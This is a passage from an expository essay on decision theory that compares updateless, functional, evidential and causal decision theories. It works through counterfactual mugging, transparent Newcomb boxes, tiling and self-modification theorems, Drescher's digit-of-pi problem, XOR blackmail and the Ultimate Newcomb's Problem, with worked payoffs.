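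A variant by Demski and colleagues shows that UDT can use evidence. Omega picks a biased coin, with every bias equally likely, and lets the agent watch some practice tosses before the one that counts. UDT uses the practice tosses exactly when Omega does. Suppose first that on tails Omega gives the agent $100 if it would have paid after those same practice tosses. The agent should then estimate the probability h of heads from them and pay if $100 × (1 − h) exceeds $10 × h, which happens when h is below 10/11. Now suppose instead that on tails Omega gives the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, across all the practice tosses it might have seen. If a certain run of practice tosses has probability r, a policy of paying after that run adds $50 × r to the expected reward and at most $10 × r to the expected cost. The agent should therefore pay no matter which practice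 tosses it has seen.

### Two open boxes

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see whether the large box holds a million dollars before deciding whether to also take the $1,000 in the other box. Here EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both, because the agent can already see what the large box holds and its choice gives no further evidence about the contents. Schwarz found that few of the one-boxers among his students were following EDT. After some discussion, many agreed that their reasons for one-boxing applied just as well to transparent boxes. They thought committing to one box makes the million likely to be there.

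The updateless answer depends on what exactly the predictor forecasts, and authors differ on this. With a perfect predictor, the results are:

| The predictor fills the large box if the agent would leave the $1,000 on seeing it... | Best policy | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| full | Leave the $1,000 if the box is full, take it if empty | $1,000,000 |
| empty | Leave the $1,000 if the box is empty, take it if full | $1,001,000 |
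| full, and also on seeing it empty | Always leave the $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

In the middle row, the agent gets the largest sum on offer because it would have done something that it never has to do.

Under the first rule, with a predictor that is right with probability q, an agent that leaves the $1,000 when the box is full and takes it when the box is empty gets $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − q) on average. An agent that always takes both gets $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − q). The first policy is better if q exceeds about 0.50025. At q = 0.99, it averages $990,010, against $11,000 for always taking both. But an agent that sees a full box and leaves the $1,000 still gets $1,000 less than it could have had.

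### Making a situation inconsistent

*Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) is an exchange between Nate Soares and an anonymous reader who suspects that problems with perfect predictors contradict themselves. Soares answers that all decision problems do in this sense, because a deterministic agent will take only one of its options and is reasoning about something impossible whenever it considers the others. Decision theories differ on which of these impossibilities an agent should consider.

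Soares's example has no predictor. An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike its brain and reverse its choice, in which case it will also need a hospital visit that costs $1,000. The problem includes the assumption that the agent knows it will take the $100 if and only if a ray has struck. An EDT agent reasons that taking the $100 would mean it had been struck and was $900 down overall, so it takes the $1, and the assumption is true of it. A CDT agent takes the $100 even when no ray has struck, which makes the assumption false, so a CDT agent can't face the problem as described. Soares counts that in CDT's favour, because the purpose of a decision procedure is to make bad futures impossible, or at least very unlikely.

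FDT extends this to predictors. Suppose that the second rule in the table applies and the agent is looking at an empty box. If the agent leaves the thousand, a perfect predictor would have foreseen this and filled the box, which contradicts the box being empty. This scene therefore never takes place, but the predictor had to imagine it to make the forecast, and the agent's response in the imagined scene determined whether the predictor put the million in the real box. Soares says that forcing the contradiction "never works, but it always would've worked". His co-author Ben Levinstein compares this to backward induction in game theory, which starts from a final move that rational players would never reach.

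The idea applies to fewer cases than it may seem to. If the predictor is fallible, such an agent will still occasionally see an empty box and leave with nothing. In counterfactual mugging, the coin lands heads half the time under either policy, so agents who would pay and agents who would refuse both face the request. Paying does rule out one bad outcome, in which the coin lands tails and Omega gives nothing. But an agent that has seen heads already knows it is not in that outcome, so the argument gives it a reason to pay only if it still counts that outcome, which an updateful agent declines to do.

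### Red and green buttons

Either version of UDT works in counterfactual mugging, and with transparent boxes under the first two rules, because a single response determines what the predictor does. Version 1.0 can fail when the agent has to coordinate several responses. In an example from *Understanding Trust*, an experimenter offers the agent a red button and a green one. After the agent presses one, the experimenter erases its memory of doing so, tells it that this is now the second round, and offers the buttons again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing for pressing one of each. It knows these payoffs throughout.

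Since the agent knows which round it is in, its observations differ between the two rounds, and UDT 1.0 chooses a response to each separately. Let g be the agent's prior probability that it presses green in the other round. Pressing green is worth $10 × g and pressing red is worth $5 × (1 − g), so red is better if g is below one third. The agent can reason this way in both rounds and end up with $5, having correctly predicted that it would probably press red in the other round. UDT 1.1 compares the four complete policies and presses green twice, because that is worth $10, while pressing red twice is worth $5 and pressing different colors is worth $0. If the experimenter didn't mention the round, the observations would be identical, one response would determine both presses, and UDT 1.0 would also press green.

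The problem can arise without memory loss. In LessWrong's version, an experimenter shows the agent a coin and offers it a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing if a simulation of the agent that saw the other side of the coin would have chosen differently. UDT 1.0 can end up choosing $10, again if it assigns the better choice a probability below one third. The third rule for open boxes creates a milder problem of the same kind. An agent that is more than 99.9% sure it would take both boxes on seeing a full one will also take both on seeing an empty one, so it never gets the million.

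### When an agent would leave itself alone

An agent stuck on red has a reason to rewrite itself, because it would get $10 if it could press green in the first round and also fix its second response as green. CDT agents often have such reasons too. Soares and Fallenstein describe one that is about to be copied and then play a prisoner's dilemma against its copy. It would rewrite itself to cooperate before the copying but not afterward, because it would then regard the copy's choice as independent of its own.

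An agent that follows UDT does what it would have committed to doing, so it should not need to make commitments. Demski and colleagues set out to prove this. They say that a property of an agent "tiles" if the agent has no motive to change it over time. They want to know which properties tile because a safeguard in an AI system is of little use if the system would later remove it.

They begin by separating what an agent does to itself from how it behaves. Some actions are self-modifying, which means that they force particular responses to particular observations. Each has a harmless look-alike. If a robot can rewire itself with a soldering iron, for instance, it can also just go through the motions. Take any policy π, replace each self-modifying action in it with its look-alike, and write the responses it would have forced directly into the policy. When no self-modifying actions are left,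 the result is the effective policy, eff(π), which looks the same from outside. The fairness assumption is then:

If eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E(u | my policy is π₁) = E(u | my policy is π₂)

The first theorem is that, given fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. Let π be any policy that includes self-modification. Its effective policy, eff(π), contains none, so eff(π) is its own effective policy. The two policies therefore have the same effective behaviour and, by fairness, the same expected utility. The agent can do just as well by acting as its modified self would, without rewriting itself. The theorem still allows the agent to be indifferent between the two policies.

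Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this. UDT 1.1 picks every response in one enormous calculation, so no later decision is left for the agent to trust. Realistic agents have to do new thinking when a situation arises, and an earlier self cannot know what that thinking will conclude. UDT 1.0 is closer to this, but it needs a second assumption to rule out cases like the buttons. Let π* be the policy that the agent actually follows. The assumption, Policy Coordination, is that if some policy π is at least as good as π* overall, then for every observation o:

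E(u | my response to o is π(o)) ≥ E(u | my response to o is π*(o))

The button example violates coordination because pressing green twice is a better policy than pressing red twice, but an agent with g below one third rates each individual green press below a red one. When fairness and coordination both hold, the second theorem follows. By fairness, eff(π*) is as good as π*, so by coordination each response in eff(π*) is at least as good as the matching response in π*. No response in eff(π*) is self-modifying, so UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying response.

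The proof is sound, but it comes close to assuming its conclusion, as Demski and colleagues complain. The agent trusts its later choices because the theorem assumes it believes they are good. A third theorem replaces Policy Coordination with narrower assumptions. The agent knows only that its other choices will come from UDT 1.0's rule, not what they will be, and each self-modification can change only one response. These assumptions are more realistic, but they require the agent to judge the value of its best later choice accurately, or overestimate it, before knowing which choice that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

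### Which predictors are fair

Some fairness assumption is unavoidable, since an environment could punish agents for leaving themselves unmodified. This assumption allows any predictor that responds only to what the agent would do, including in situations that never arise. Omega, the predictors with open boxes, and No-mega all qualify. No-mega costs payers money, but it does so because of how they would behave.

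The assumption excludes predictors that treat agents differently because of how they work, even when they behave the same. For example, a predictor might fine programs written in C++ but not those written in Python, or fill the box only for agents that rewired themselves to one-box and not for those that would have one-boxed anyway. The assumption also excludes predictors that reward a decision theory by name, much as Schwarz's dinner host did.

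This is looser than Sjölander's condition that theories affect payoffs only through acts. Newcomb's problem violates that condition but satisfies Policy Fairness if the forecast depends only on the agent's effective policy. Neal's bowling-score problem can also satisfy Policy Fairness, even though the predictor never examines the agent's policy, as long as the agent does not think that rewriting itself is correlated with a particular score. The assumption uses the agent's own expectations, so an agent that only suspects that a predictor rewards self-modification may have reason to modify itself.

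Much human prediction is probably unfair in this sense. A lender may turn down a borrower who would repay after hesitating for a long time and accept one who would repay without hesitating. If the model does not count hesitating as an action, the two borrowers have the same effective policy, and the theorems do not apply to a borrower who could train himself not to hesitate.

### Paying when the loss is certain

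Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, calls some of the theory's recommendations insane in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not infallible, at predicting who will pay, and you are certain never to face anything like this again. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you *are* being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option. He concedes that neither side can settle this clash of judgements from neutral premises.

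The philosopher MacAskill describes a more extreme case with open boxes. A long-dead predictor, wrong only once in a trillion trillion times, put a bomb in the left box if she expected you to take the right one, and otherwise put nothing in it. The right box is safe but carries a small cost. You see a bomb in the left box. Under the prior, a policy of taking the left box even when you see a bomb has a one in a trillion trillion chance of a horrible death, while taking the right box incurs the small cost almost every time. Under UDT, you should therefore take the left box despite the bomb, unless you consider the death more than about a trillion trillion times as bad as the cost.

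One reply is that agents who follow such advice do better overall. As in Newcomb's problem, this depends on which agents we compare, and FDT agents do better only if we also count the situations they avoid. Schwarz agrees that an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime should count these situations, but doubts that the engineer would always choose FDT. The engineer could instead give a CDT agent different desires. A CDT agent that would rather be exposed than give in to a blackmailer refuses to pay, and one that cares about its twin's prison sentence as much as its own stays silent. These agents would still take both transparent boxes, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise.

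His oddest case concerns a man deciding whether to have children. He is sure that they would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. This result depends on both halves of the theory. An agent that updated on its own existence would treat its existence as settled, and an updateless CDT agent would see that its policy could not affect its father. The case is therefore an objection to the combination, and someone who accepted it as a refutation could still pay Omega.

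### Good acts and good policies

MacAskill suggests a compromise he calls global CDT, which evaluates both acts and characters. The best character may sometimes produce an act that is not the best. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, defecting can be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. Daniel Herrmann similarly holds that UDT applies EDT's standard to policies while EDT applies it to acts, so they are answers to different questions and need not conflict. Soares's anonymous correspondent takes much the same view of FDT, holding that it is best beforehand but that someone who cares about how their own life goes from here should do whatever is best given what they now know.

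Standard game theory already distinguishes between plans that are good to adopt and plans that are good to carry out. In an example from LessWrong, Alice threatens to beat Bob up if he steals from her. If she is the type to follow through, Bob won't steal, and neither can gain by changing only their own strategy. But game theorists usually discard this equilibrium, because carrying out the threat after a theft would only leave Alice worse off. Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* discusses the principle that a plan is rational to choose if and only if it is rational to carry out at every step. If we judge each step by CDT, Alice's threat violates this principle, and so does a plan to pay Omega.

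Demski rejects the compromise for two reasons. First, he thinks a decision problem should include how the agent came to be in it. He would define a problem as a function that takes a whole decision procedure, consults it at one or more points, and returns a world. We can then score procedures by their average results, provided they are given accurate beliefs about their situation. This definition leaves only one question to answer, and procedures that pay get higher scores. Second, he sees an agent as a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, much as an animal's organs all work to keep it alive, so advice that sets those decisions against one another is bad advice to the agent.

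The first argument will not persuade anyone who denies that the average over both sides of the coin matters after heads. A symmetrical mugging does not rely on averages. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $10, then gives the agent $100 if it would have paid on the other side. An agent that always pays gains $90, and one that always refuses gets nothing. Refusing is supposedly right on both heads and tails, yet an agent that always refuses is certain to be worse off. This counts heavily against updateful CDT. It is less of a problem for EDT, since an agent that expects to treat both sides alike can take its payment as evidence that it will receive the $100. This evidence is weaker if Omega asks for different amounts on the two sides. In the original mugging, an agent that pays after seeing heads still loses money, because the benefit could only have come on tails.

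Demski's second argument does not entirely rule out refusing to pay, because he allows that an agent might care specifically about how things go in the actual world, whichever that turns out to be. Its decisions on heads and tails would then have somewhat different aims, so the agent would not be working against itself by refusing. He also admits that UDT has a disadvantage. CDT and EDT need only the agent's current beliefs, but UDT also needs a prior from somewhere, and the choice of prior becomes a serious question when the coin is replaced by a mathematical fact.

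### Predictions as effects of a policy

Barnett offers a way to justify paying Omega without supposing that a fixed computation gave a different output. Barnett thinks CDT is right to count only causal dependence but wrong to treat predictors and simulations as irrelevant to the decision. Predictors respond to how the agent would act in a given scenario, so Barnett's policy-based causal decision theory (PCDT) represents the agent's policy in Pearl's causal graphs and has the agent choose among policies. If the policy causes both the act and the forecast, the $100 on tails is an ordinary effect of a policy of paying.

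For this to work, the agent must not condition on certain observations, such as the coin having landed heads. Barnett admits that this is counterintuitive, but argues that predictions could not otherwise matter in the right way, and that not conditioning is a virtue in an agent that needs to give reliable assurances. For example, Alice's threat works only if Bob's theft would not change her mind. Barnett also rejects reassurances like Schwarz's that a problem hardly ever comes up. That might excuse a design for a practical machine, but a theory of ideal rationality has to handle every case.

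PCDT resembles the updateless CDT of the earlier table, and its verdicts depend largely on when the agent's policy comes into existence, a question Barnett addresses directly. If the policy exists before Omega scans the agent, the simulation is an effect of the policy and the agent should pay. If the policy only comes into existence when the agent deliberates, after the scan, the simulation is not an effect of it and CDT's reason for refusing applies again. Likewise, a twin's choice depends causally on the agent's policy only if the policy existed before the copying. The causal approach has a clear advantage in Schwarz's case of the reluctant parent. The father made his choice before the son had any policy, so the son can stay childless without imagining that he was never born.

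## The digit of pi and the termite letter

With transparent boxes, the agent learns what the predictor forecast by seeing whether the large box is full or empty. In the next two cases, what the agent sees depends on both a forecast of what it will choose and an unrelated fact. After the agent has seen it, its choice seems to determine that fact.

### A full box and a distant digit

*A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (Drescher, 2010) adds a digit of pi to the transparent boxes problem. The predictor picks a very large number i at random and tells the agent what it is. The agent cannot compute the i-th digit of pi, so it assigns a probability of 0.1 to the digit being zero. The predictor can compute the digit and can simulate without error how the agent would respond to a full box. It puts $1,000,000 in the large box if exactly one of two things is true: the agent would leave the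 $1,000 if it saw the large box full, or the digit is zero. Logicians call this "exactly one" relation xor, short for "exclusive or".

An agent that finds the large box empty should take the $1,000, because the predictor never looks at that response. That leaves two policies to compare:

| On seeing a full box, the agent would... | Digit is zero (probability 0.1) | Digit is not zero (probability 0.9) | Average |
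|---|---|---|---|
| leave the $1,000 | box empty, gets $1,000 | box full, gets $1,000,000 | $900,100 |
| take both | box full, gets $1,001,000 | box empty, gets $1,000 | $101,000 |

Under the prior, leaving the $1,000 is a much better policy than taking both boxes. Suppose the agent looks and sees that the box is full. It knows that exactly one of the two conditions holds. If it leaves the $1,000, the first condition holds, so the digit is not zero. If it takes both boxes, the first condition fails, so the digit is zero.

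Drescher asks what happens if the agent also strongly wants the digit to be zero. The agent would then seem to have an excellent reason to take both boxes, even though nobody can choose a digit of pi.

He explains the mistake by imagining many trials, each with a different agent and a different digit. Of a thousand agents who would leave the $1,000, about 100 have a zero and find the box empty, while the other 900 find it full. Of a thousand who would take both, about 100 have a zero and find the box full, while the other 900 find it empty. The digit is zero a tenth of the time in both groups, and the agents' policy affects only which of them see a full box.

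One reader objected that every agent who saw a full box and took both got the million, the thousand and the zero, and asked why one shouldn't choose to be such an agent. Drescher answered that taking both works only if the box would still have been full, and that it would probably have been empty for an agent that takes both. This is the earlier disagreement about which agents to compare, since the reader counts only those who saw a full box and Drescher counts all of them.

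The pattern is that of the wet street: the forecast and the digit are independent until someone observes a common effect of both.

### Why TDT tried to choose the digit

Drescher aimed the case at TDT, which Yudkowsky had summarised the previous August in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). A TDT agent treats its choice as fixing the output of the computation it is running and of every computation that depends on it. When Drescher asked what "depends" meant, Yudkowsky answered that a computation D depends on a computation C if supposing different outputs for C lets us infer new facts about D's output, given what we already know.

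That definition works for two calculators. But an agent looking at a full box already knows that exactly one of the two conditions holds, so it can infer the digit from any supposed choice. The definition therefore makes the digit depend on the choice, and a TDT agent that imagined choosing differently would also imagine a different digit. In his summary, Yudkowsky did mention the relevant exception, that observing a common descendant can link two otherwise independent variables.

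Dai replied that the problem is straightforward for UDT. Leaving out the wish about pi, his program amounts to this:

```
def world(digit_is_zero):
    would_leave = agent("full") == "leave"
    if would_leave != digit_is_zero:
        return 1000000 if would_leave else 1001000
    return 1000
```

The third line tests whether exactly one condition is true. Even when a UDT agent's input is "full", it runs through this program once for each policy, using the digit's prior probability of 0.1, and gets the averages in the table.

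Dai also added a billion dollars to the payoff whenever the digit is zero. The policy of leaving the $1,000 is then worth $100,900,100, and the policy of taking both boxes $100,101,000. The gap is still $799,100, because an agent following either policy gets the billion a tenth of the time. An agent that had updated on the full box would compare $1,000,000 with $1,001,001,000. Without the billion, CDT and EDT agents still take both boxes for the extra $1,000, as they do with ordinary transparent boxes.

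Yudkowsky offered a harsher puzzle that he thought should stay unsolvable. An agent must pick red or green, and Omega tells it that a simulation of it, given this same message, picked the wrong color and was shot. Whichever color the agent picks, it can deduce that the other was right. Suppose each color is equally likely to be right, and Omega sends the message only if the simulated agent gets it wrong. The agent's answer to the message then affects when Omega sends it, but not which color is right. An agent that would answer "red" hears the message only when green is right, and dies. When red is right, it hears nothing, infers that red is right, and survives. Its overall chance of survival is one half, the same as if Omega never sent messages and it had to guess.

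### Two repairs and a rejoinder

Yudkowsky wanted to repair TDT as well. In his reply to Drescher, he proposed two ways to do it.

The first is to build a graph of mathematical facts, with arrows showing which facts make which others true. The agent's choice and the digit would each have an arrow to the fact that exactly one condition holds. Changing the choice would change that combined fact but not the digit. This matches most people's intuition, but Yudkowsky admitted that he could not fully justify it, because the output of a fixed computation is as constant as a digit of pi. Drescher doubted that mathematical facts have anything like causes, or that such a graph would be free of loops. He also asked why anyone with a general method for working out mathematical counterfactuals would use it only to find dependencies, when they could use it to work out directly whether leaving the $1,000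 leads to a million. Dai replied that this was basically what UDT did, with his "mathematical intuition" as the method.

The second repair, which Yudkowsky preferred, distinguishes mathematical knowledge by how the agent acquired it. Here the agent has seen a box whose contents depend on the two conditions, rather than proved that exactly one of them holds. So the agent should draw the box as a physical event, with one arrow from the forecast and another from the digit. Because arrows run one way, a change to the choice affects the box but not the digit.

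Yudkowsky warned that without such a rule, a choice ends up correlated with things like "the price of fish and whether it's raining outside". Anyone who knows enough can create such a correlation. Suppose a reliable forecaster phones to say that either you will take the stairs today or it is raining, but not both. Taking the stairs then seems to guarantee dry weather. The forecaster could have used any fact in place of the rain, including whether two unrelated numbers match.

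Drescher replied that physical and mathematical knowledge are hard to separate. Someone who reads an automatic theorem prover's printout saying that a conjecture is true has made a physical observation, but must still treat the result as mathematical knowledge, or TDT will make even worse errors. But then a predictor could simulate the whole universe, derive as a theorem about its laws and starting conditions that the box will hold a million dollars, and tell the agent this theorem. The agent would then have the troublesome fact in mathematical form without ever opening its eyes. One could even regard the universe as a computer working out its own consequences, in which case every observation reports a mathematical result.

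This seems to defeat the second repair as first stated. In Yudkowsky's revised version, a choice can control another output only if the correlation between them doesn't come from someone having already computed the choice. Once a computation has finished and affected something, everything it influences belongs to the physical part of the graph, where arrows run one way. Drescher's theorem about the universe causes no trouble for this version, because the predictor had to simulate the agent to derive it.

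The revised rule also handles a case that Yudkowsky did not have in mind. Omega tells an agent that it and a player called X will make the same move in a prisoner's dilemma. But X might be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it, and Omega might have noticed the match by running the agent and reading the paper. The agent would gain nothing by cooperating, because the paper would still have "Defect" on it. It would be different if, before running either of two programs, someone had compared their code and proved that they must agree. One reader objected that the source of a known correlation is irrelevant, since only matching moves are possible. Another, who seems right, pointed out that if Omega said the agent's answer would match a digit of pi, the agent still couldn't choose the digit.

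Yudkowsky conceded that his rule looked ad hoc and could only hope it was a special case of something more elegant. Drescher thought the rule might be circular, because the arrows are supposed to show what depends on the agent's choice, but the agent must already know this to draw them.

There is a further difficulty if the agent still updates on what it sees. Pearl's procedure for counterfactuals uses the observation to revise beliefs about the causes, then changes the chosen node, and finally recomputes whatever lies downstream. An agent looking at a full box would therefore begin by asking how likely a zero is, and the answer depends on what it expected of itself. If c is the probability it gave to leaving the $1,000 on seeing a full box, then:

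P(zero | full) = 0.1 × (1 − c) / (0.1 × (1 − c) + 0.9 × c)

If the agent holds the digit at this probability, it does better by leaving the $1,000 only if c is above about 0.1. An agent sure that it would leave the $1,000 infers that the digit is not zero and that taking both would have meant an empty box, so it leaves the $1,000. An agent sure that it would take both infers that the digit is zero and that leaving the $1,000 would have meant an empty box, so it takes both. Each agent does what it expected to do, so the repair, which stops the agent from trying to choose the digit, does not by itself lead it to the better policy. UDT agents avoid this problem because they keep the probability of a zero at 0.1 throughout.

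Another of Drescher's readers suggested what might be a simpler fix, which is to forbid any inference from the choice, through a physical observation, to a mathematical fact. Someone else soon produced a game in which following this rule costs the agent money. A hidden computation yields 0, 1 or 2, and the agent must also pick 0, 1 or 2. The two numbers are added and the sum is divided by 3, and the agent receives $1, $10 or $100 for a remainder of 0, 1 or 2 respectively. A screen shows the remainder when the hidden number minus a perfect forecast of the agent's pick is divided by 3.

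The best policy is to pick one more than the number on the screen, or 0 if the screen shows 2. This earns $100 whatever the hidden number is. If the hidden number is 1, for example, the screen shows 0, the agent picks 1, and the sum of 2 earns $100. An agent that refuses to infer anything about the hidden number from the screen can only guess, and averages $37 if the three numbers are equally likely. The game is not fully specified, since under some policies no number on the screen would be consistent with the forecast. Still, it shows that an observation can be useful even when it depends partly on a forecast of the agent's own choice.

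### A letter about termites

The best-known case of this kind is XOR blackmail, which Soares and Fallenstein devised. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a homeowner has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumor is true and perfectly forecasts how she would respond to a certain letter. She then receives the letter, in which the predictor asks for $1,000 and explains that it sent the letter if and only if exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and she will pay on receiving the letter, or there are termites and she will not pay.

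In *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to calling this blackmail because the predictor did not put the termites there, does not threaten to do anything if she refuses, and sells only good news.

Let t be the probability of termites before any letter comes. If the owner's policy is to pay, the letter comes only when the house is sound. If her policy is to refuse, it comes only when the house is infested. Her expected losses are:

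Pay: $1,000,000 × t + $1,000 × (1 − t)

Refuse: $1,000,000 × t

The policy of refusing costs $1,000 × (1 − t) less on average than the policy of paying, so it is better unless termites are certain. At t = 0.1, the policy of paying costs $100,900 on average and the policy of refusing costs $100,000. The probability of termites is t under both policies, much as the probability for the digit stayed at 0.1.

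An ordinary EDT agent conditions on the letter as well as on its act. Given the letter, it loses $1,000 if it pays, since that means there are no termites, and $1,000,000 if it refuses, since that means there are termites. It therefore pays, and it still pays if the predictor has a small error rate. If the predictor is right 99% of the time and t is 0.1, the probability of termites given the letter is about 0.1% if the agent pays and about 92% if it refuses.

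The defence of EDT in the umbrella case, which relied on the agent knowing its own motives, does not work here. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, the agent pays even with perfect self-knowledge, because its uncertainty is about the termites. Paying would also pass the ratification test, which requires an act to still look best to an agent that is sure it will perform it. An agent that is sure it will pay still thinks that refusing would mean termites. Only an agent that gives paying a probability of exactly zero avoids this reasoning, because it cannot condition on something it considers impossible.

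In *XOR Blackmail*, Melas Kyriazi (2023) draws one causal arrow from the owner's policy to the letter and another from the termites to the letter. In the paper's example, the probability of termites is 10% and the owner tosses a fair coin to decide whether to pay. The letter then has a 50% chance of arriving whether or not there are termites, so receiving it leaves the probability of termites at 10%. But once the owner has the letter and sees how the coin landed, she knows for certain whether her house is infested.

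CDT, FDT and updateless EDT agents all refuse, though for different reasons. A CDT agent may change its estimate of the chance of termites after reading the letter, but paying would not remove them, so it keeps its $1,000. An updateless EDT agent conditions on its policy and not on the letter. Before the letter, its policy is no evidence about termites, so it compares only the two expected losses above. An FDT agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output. That would change the forecast and therefore whether the letter comes, but not whether there are termites.

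Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference between CDT and FDT by asking what each agent thinks would have happened if it had paid. When the house is infested and the agent has refused to pay, the CDT agent thinks it would still have received the letter, still had termites, and lost another $1,000. That could happen only if the perfect predictor had made a mistake. The FDT agent thinks the letter would not have come. This difference does not affect what they do in the termite case, because both agents think the termites would have been there anyway. It does affect what they do with Drescher's boxes, because there the forecast helps determine whether the agent finds a million dollars.

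In the MIRI exchange about bad outcomes, Soares describes the owner's choice in terms of four conceivable worlds, with or without the letter and with or without termites. Because the predictor is perfect, only two of them are possible. If she would refuse to pay, they are the world with both the letter and termites and the world with neither. If she would pay, they are the world with only the letter and the world with only termites. She can choose which pair is possible, but not how likely termites are. Paying means spending $1,000 to ensure that the letter comes only if the house has no termites.

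If a thousand owners each have a 10% chance of termites, about a hundred houses will be infested whatever the owners' policy. If they would all pay, the predictor sends about 900 letters and collects $900,000. If they would all refuse, it sends about 100 letters and collects nothing. A policy of paying therefore leaves the owners worse off by $900 each on average. An EDT agent could reply that owners who receive the letter and pay lose $1,000 each, while those who receive it and refuse lose a million. These losses differ only because the predictor sends the letters to uninfested houses if the owners would pay and to infested houses if they would refuse.

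Lewis had Newcomb's problem in mind when he charged that EDT commends the ostrich as rational. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with him, but think Newcomb's problem does not support the charge, because FDT and other rivals of EDT also take one box there. The termite letter supports it much better. An owner with a policy of paying gets better news when the letter comes, but has exactly as many termites as one who refuses.

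### Starting out with the mixed fact

In both cases, updateless evidential reasoning succeeds because the agent's prior treats its policy as independent of the digit or the termites. The agent then learns the mixed fact, that exactly one of two things is true, by observation, and does not condition on it. But suppose that the mixed fact is already in the prior. For example, a homeowner might read about updateless EDT after opening the letter, and adopt her current beliefs as her prior. With t = 0.1, the expected payoffs for updateless EDT change as follows:

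| Policy | Prior without the mixed fact | Prior with the mixed fact |
|---|---|---|
| Full box: leave the $1,000 | $900,100 | $1,000,000 |
| Full box: take both | $101,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Letter: pay | −$100,900 | −$1,000 |
| Letter: refuse | −$100,000 | −$1,000,000 |

In the right-hand column, both recommendations reverse. The agent takes both boxes and pays for the letter, as an ordinary EDT agent does. It doesn't update on anything it learns after its starting point, but the misleading correlation was already present then. A good predictor will have foreseen these choices, so the agent will usually find the large box empty, and it will pay $1,000 whenever its house is sound.

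Even a trace of the mixed fact can be enough for updateless EDT to recommend paying. Paying costs at most $1,000 and termites cost $1,000,000, so the recommendation holds if the prior probability of termites is more than 0.1 percentage points higher under a policy of refusing than under a policy of paying.

Reasoning by causes or logical dependence is more reliable. An FDT agent whose graph has no arrow from its decision to the termites refuses to pay even if it starts out knowing that the letter will come. It is less reliable with the boxes, because if it starts out certain that the box is full, it is in the same position as the agent that updated and then applied Pearl's procedure. It then leaves the $1,000 only if it already gave itself more than about a 10% chance of doing so.

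Drescher raised a version of this problem in reply to Dai. Someone who writes a world program has to decide which facts the agent receives as inputs and which to build into the program or leave as background knowledge. The agent leaves only the inputs out of its reasoning about what its choice affects. A different program could describe the same physical events and lead the agent to take both boxes, so Drescher suspected that Dai's choice of program had already determined the answer. Dai replied that a real UDT agent would start with all possible world programs. Its memories, its observations and even Omega's explanation of the game would count as inputs. A letter in memory is therefore harmless to an agent that has been updateless from the beginning. Dai's reply does not help the homeowner who converts to UDT late, or a machine whose designers gave it starting beliefs that already reflected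 forecasts of its behaviour.

The trouble comes from the mixture, not from the amount of mathematics in the prior, which is a separate question. Suppose the prior includes the digit itself, and the simulated agent knows it too. The agent then leaves the $1,000 if the digit is not zero and takes both boxes if it is. The box is full every time, and averaged over many digits the agent gets $1,000,100, which is more than either policy in the first table. The trouble arises when the agent knows only that exactly one of the two conditions holds, because the digit then seems to depend on the agent's choice.

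An agent that finds a mixed fact among its starting beliefs could try to work out what it would have believed without that fact, but it needs to know where the fact came from. Suppose the fact is a correlation between the agent's choice and another program's output. The agent should set the correlation aside if it came from a predictor that ran both programs and reported on the results, but keep it if it came from someone who studied the programs and proved that they must agree. If the agent knows only that the two outputs are linked, it cannot tell which case it is in.

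## The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem: a match with an independent random number

*The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes a case where CDT and EDT both disagree with FDT, as they do about transparent boxes. So choosing between these two standard theories case by case would not always give FDT's answer, even though EDT agrees with FDT about Newcomb's problem and CDT agrees with FDT about the termite letter.

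An agent can take box B alone or both boxes. Box A holds $1,000. Box B displays the number 1033, and Omega's bank pays the agent $1,000,000 if the number in box B is prime and nothing if it is composite. Omega picks a prime if it expects the agent to take only box B, and a composite if it expects the agent to take both. Separately, a lottery has drawn a random number, and it pays the agent $2,000,000 if that number is composite, whichever boxes the agent takes. The lottery number is also 1033.

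The agent has played a few thousand times before, and the two numbers have never matched until now. Omega knew the lottery number when it made its forecast, and its forecasts are right 99.9% of the time, including on days when the numbers match. The agent has two minutes and no calculator, and a runaway trolley will hit the agent if it tries to factor the number. The trolley is included because 1033 is prime, and an agent that worked this out would no longer face the intended problem. One reader suggested encrypting both numbers instead, so that the agent could see that they match but not what they are.

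### Two reasons for taking both boxes

A CDT agent takes both boxes for its usual reason: it treats both numbers as fixed, and box A adds $1,000.

An EDT agent takes both for a different reason. Because the numbers match, its choice is evidence about the lottery as well as about Omega's payment. With Omega right 99.9% of the time, the expected payoffs are:

One box: 0.999 × $1,000,000 + 0.001 × $2,000,000 = $1,001,000

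Both boxes: 0.999 × $2,001,000 + 0.001 × $1,001,000 = $2,000,000

The EDT agent would rather learn that 1033 is composite, and taking both boxes is strong evidence that it is. When the numbers differ, its choice is no evidence about the lottery, and it takes one box as in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Its policy is therefore to take both boxes only when the numbers match.

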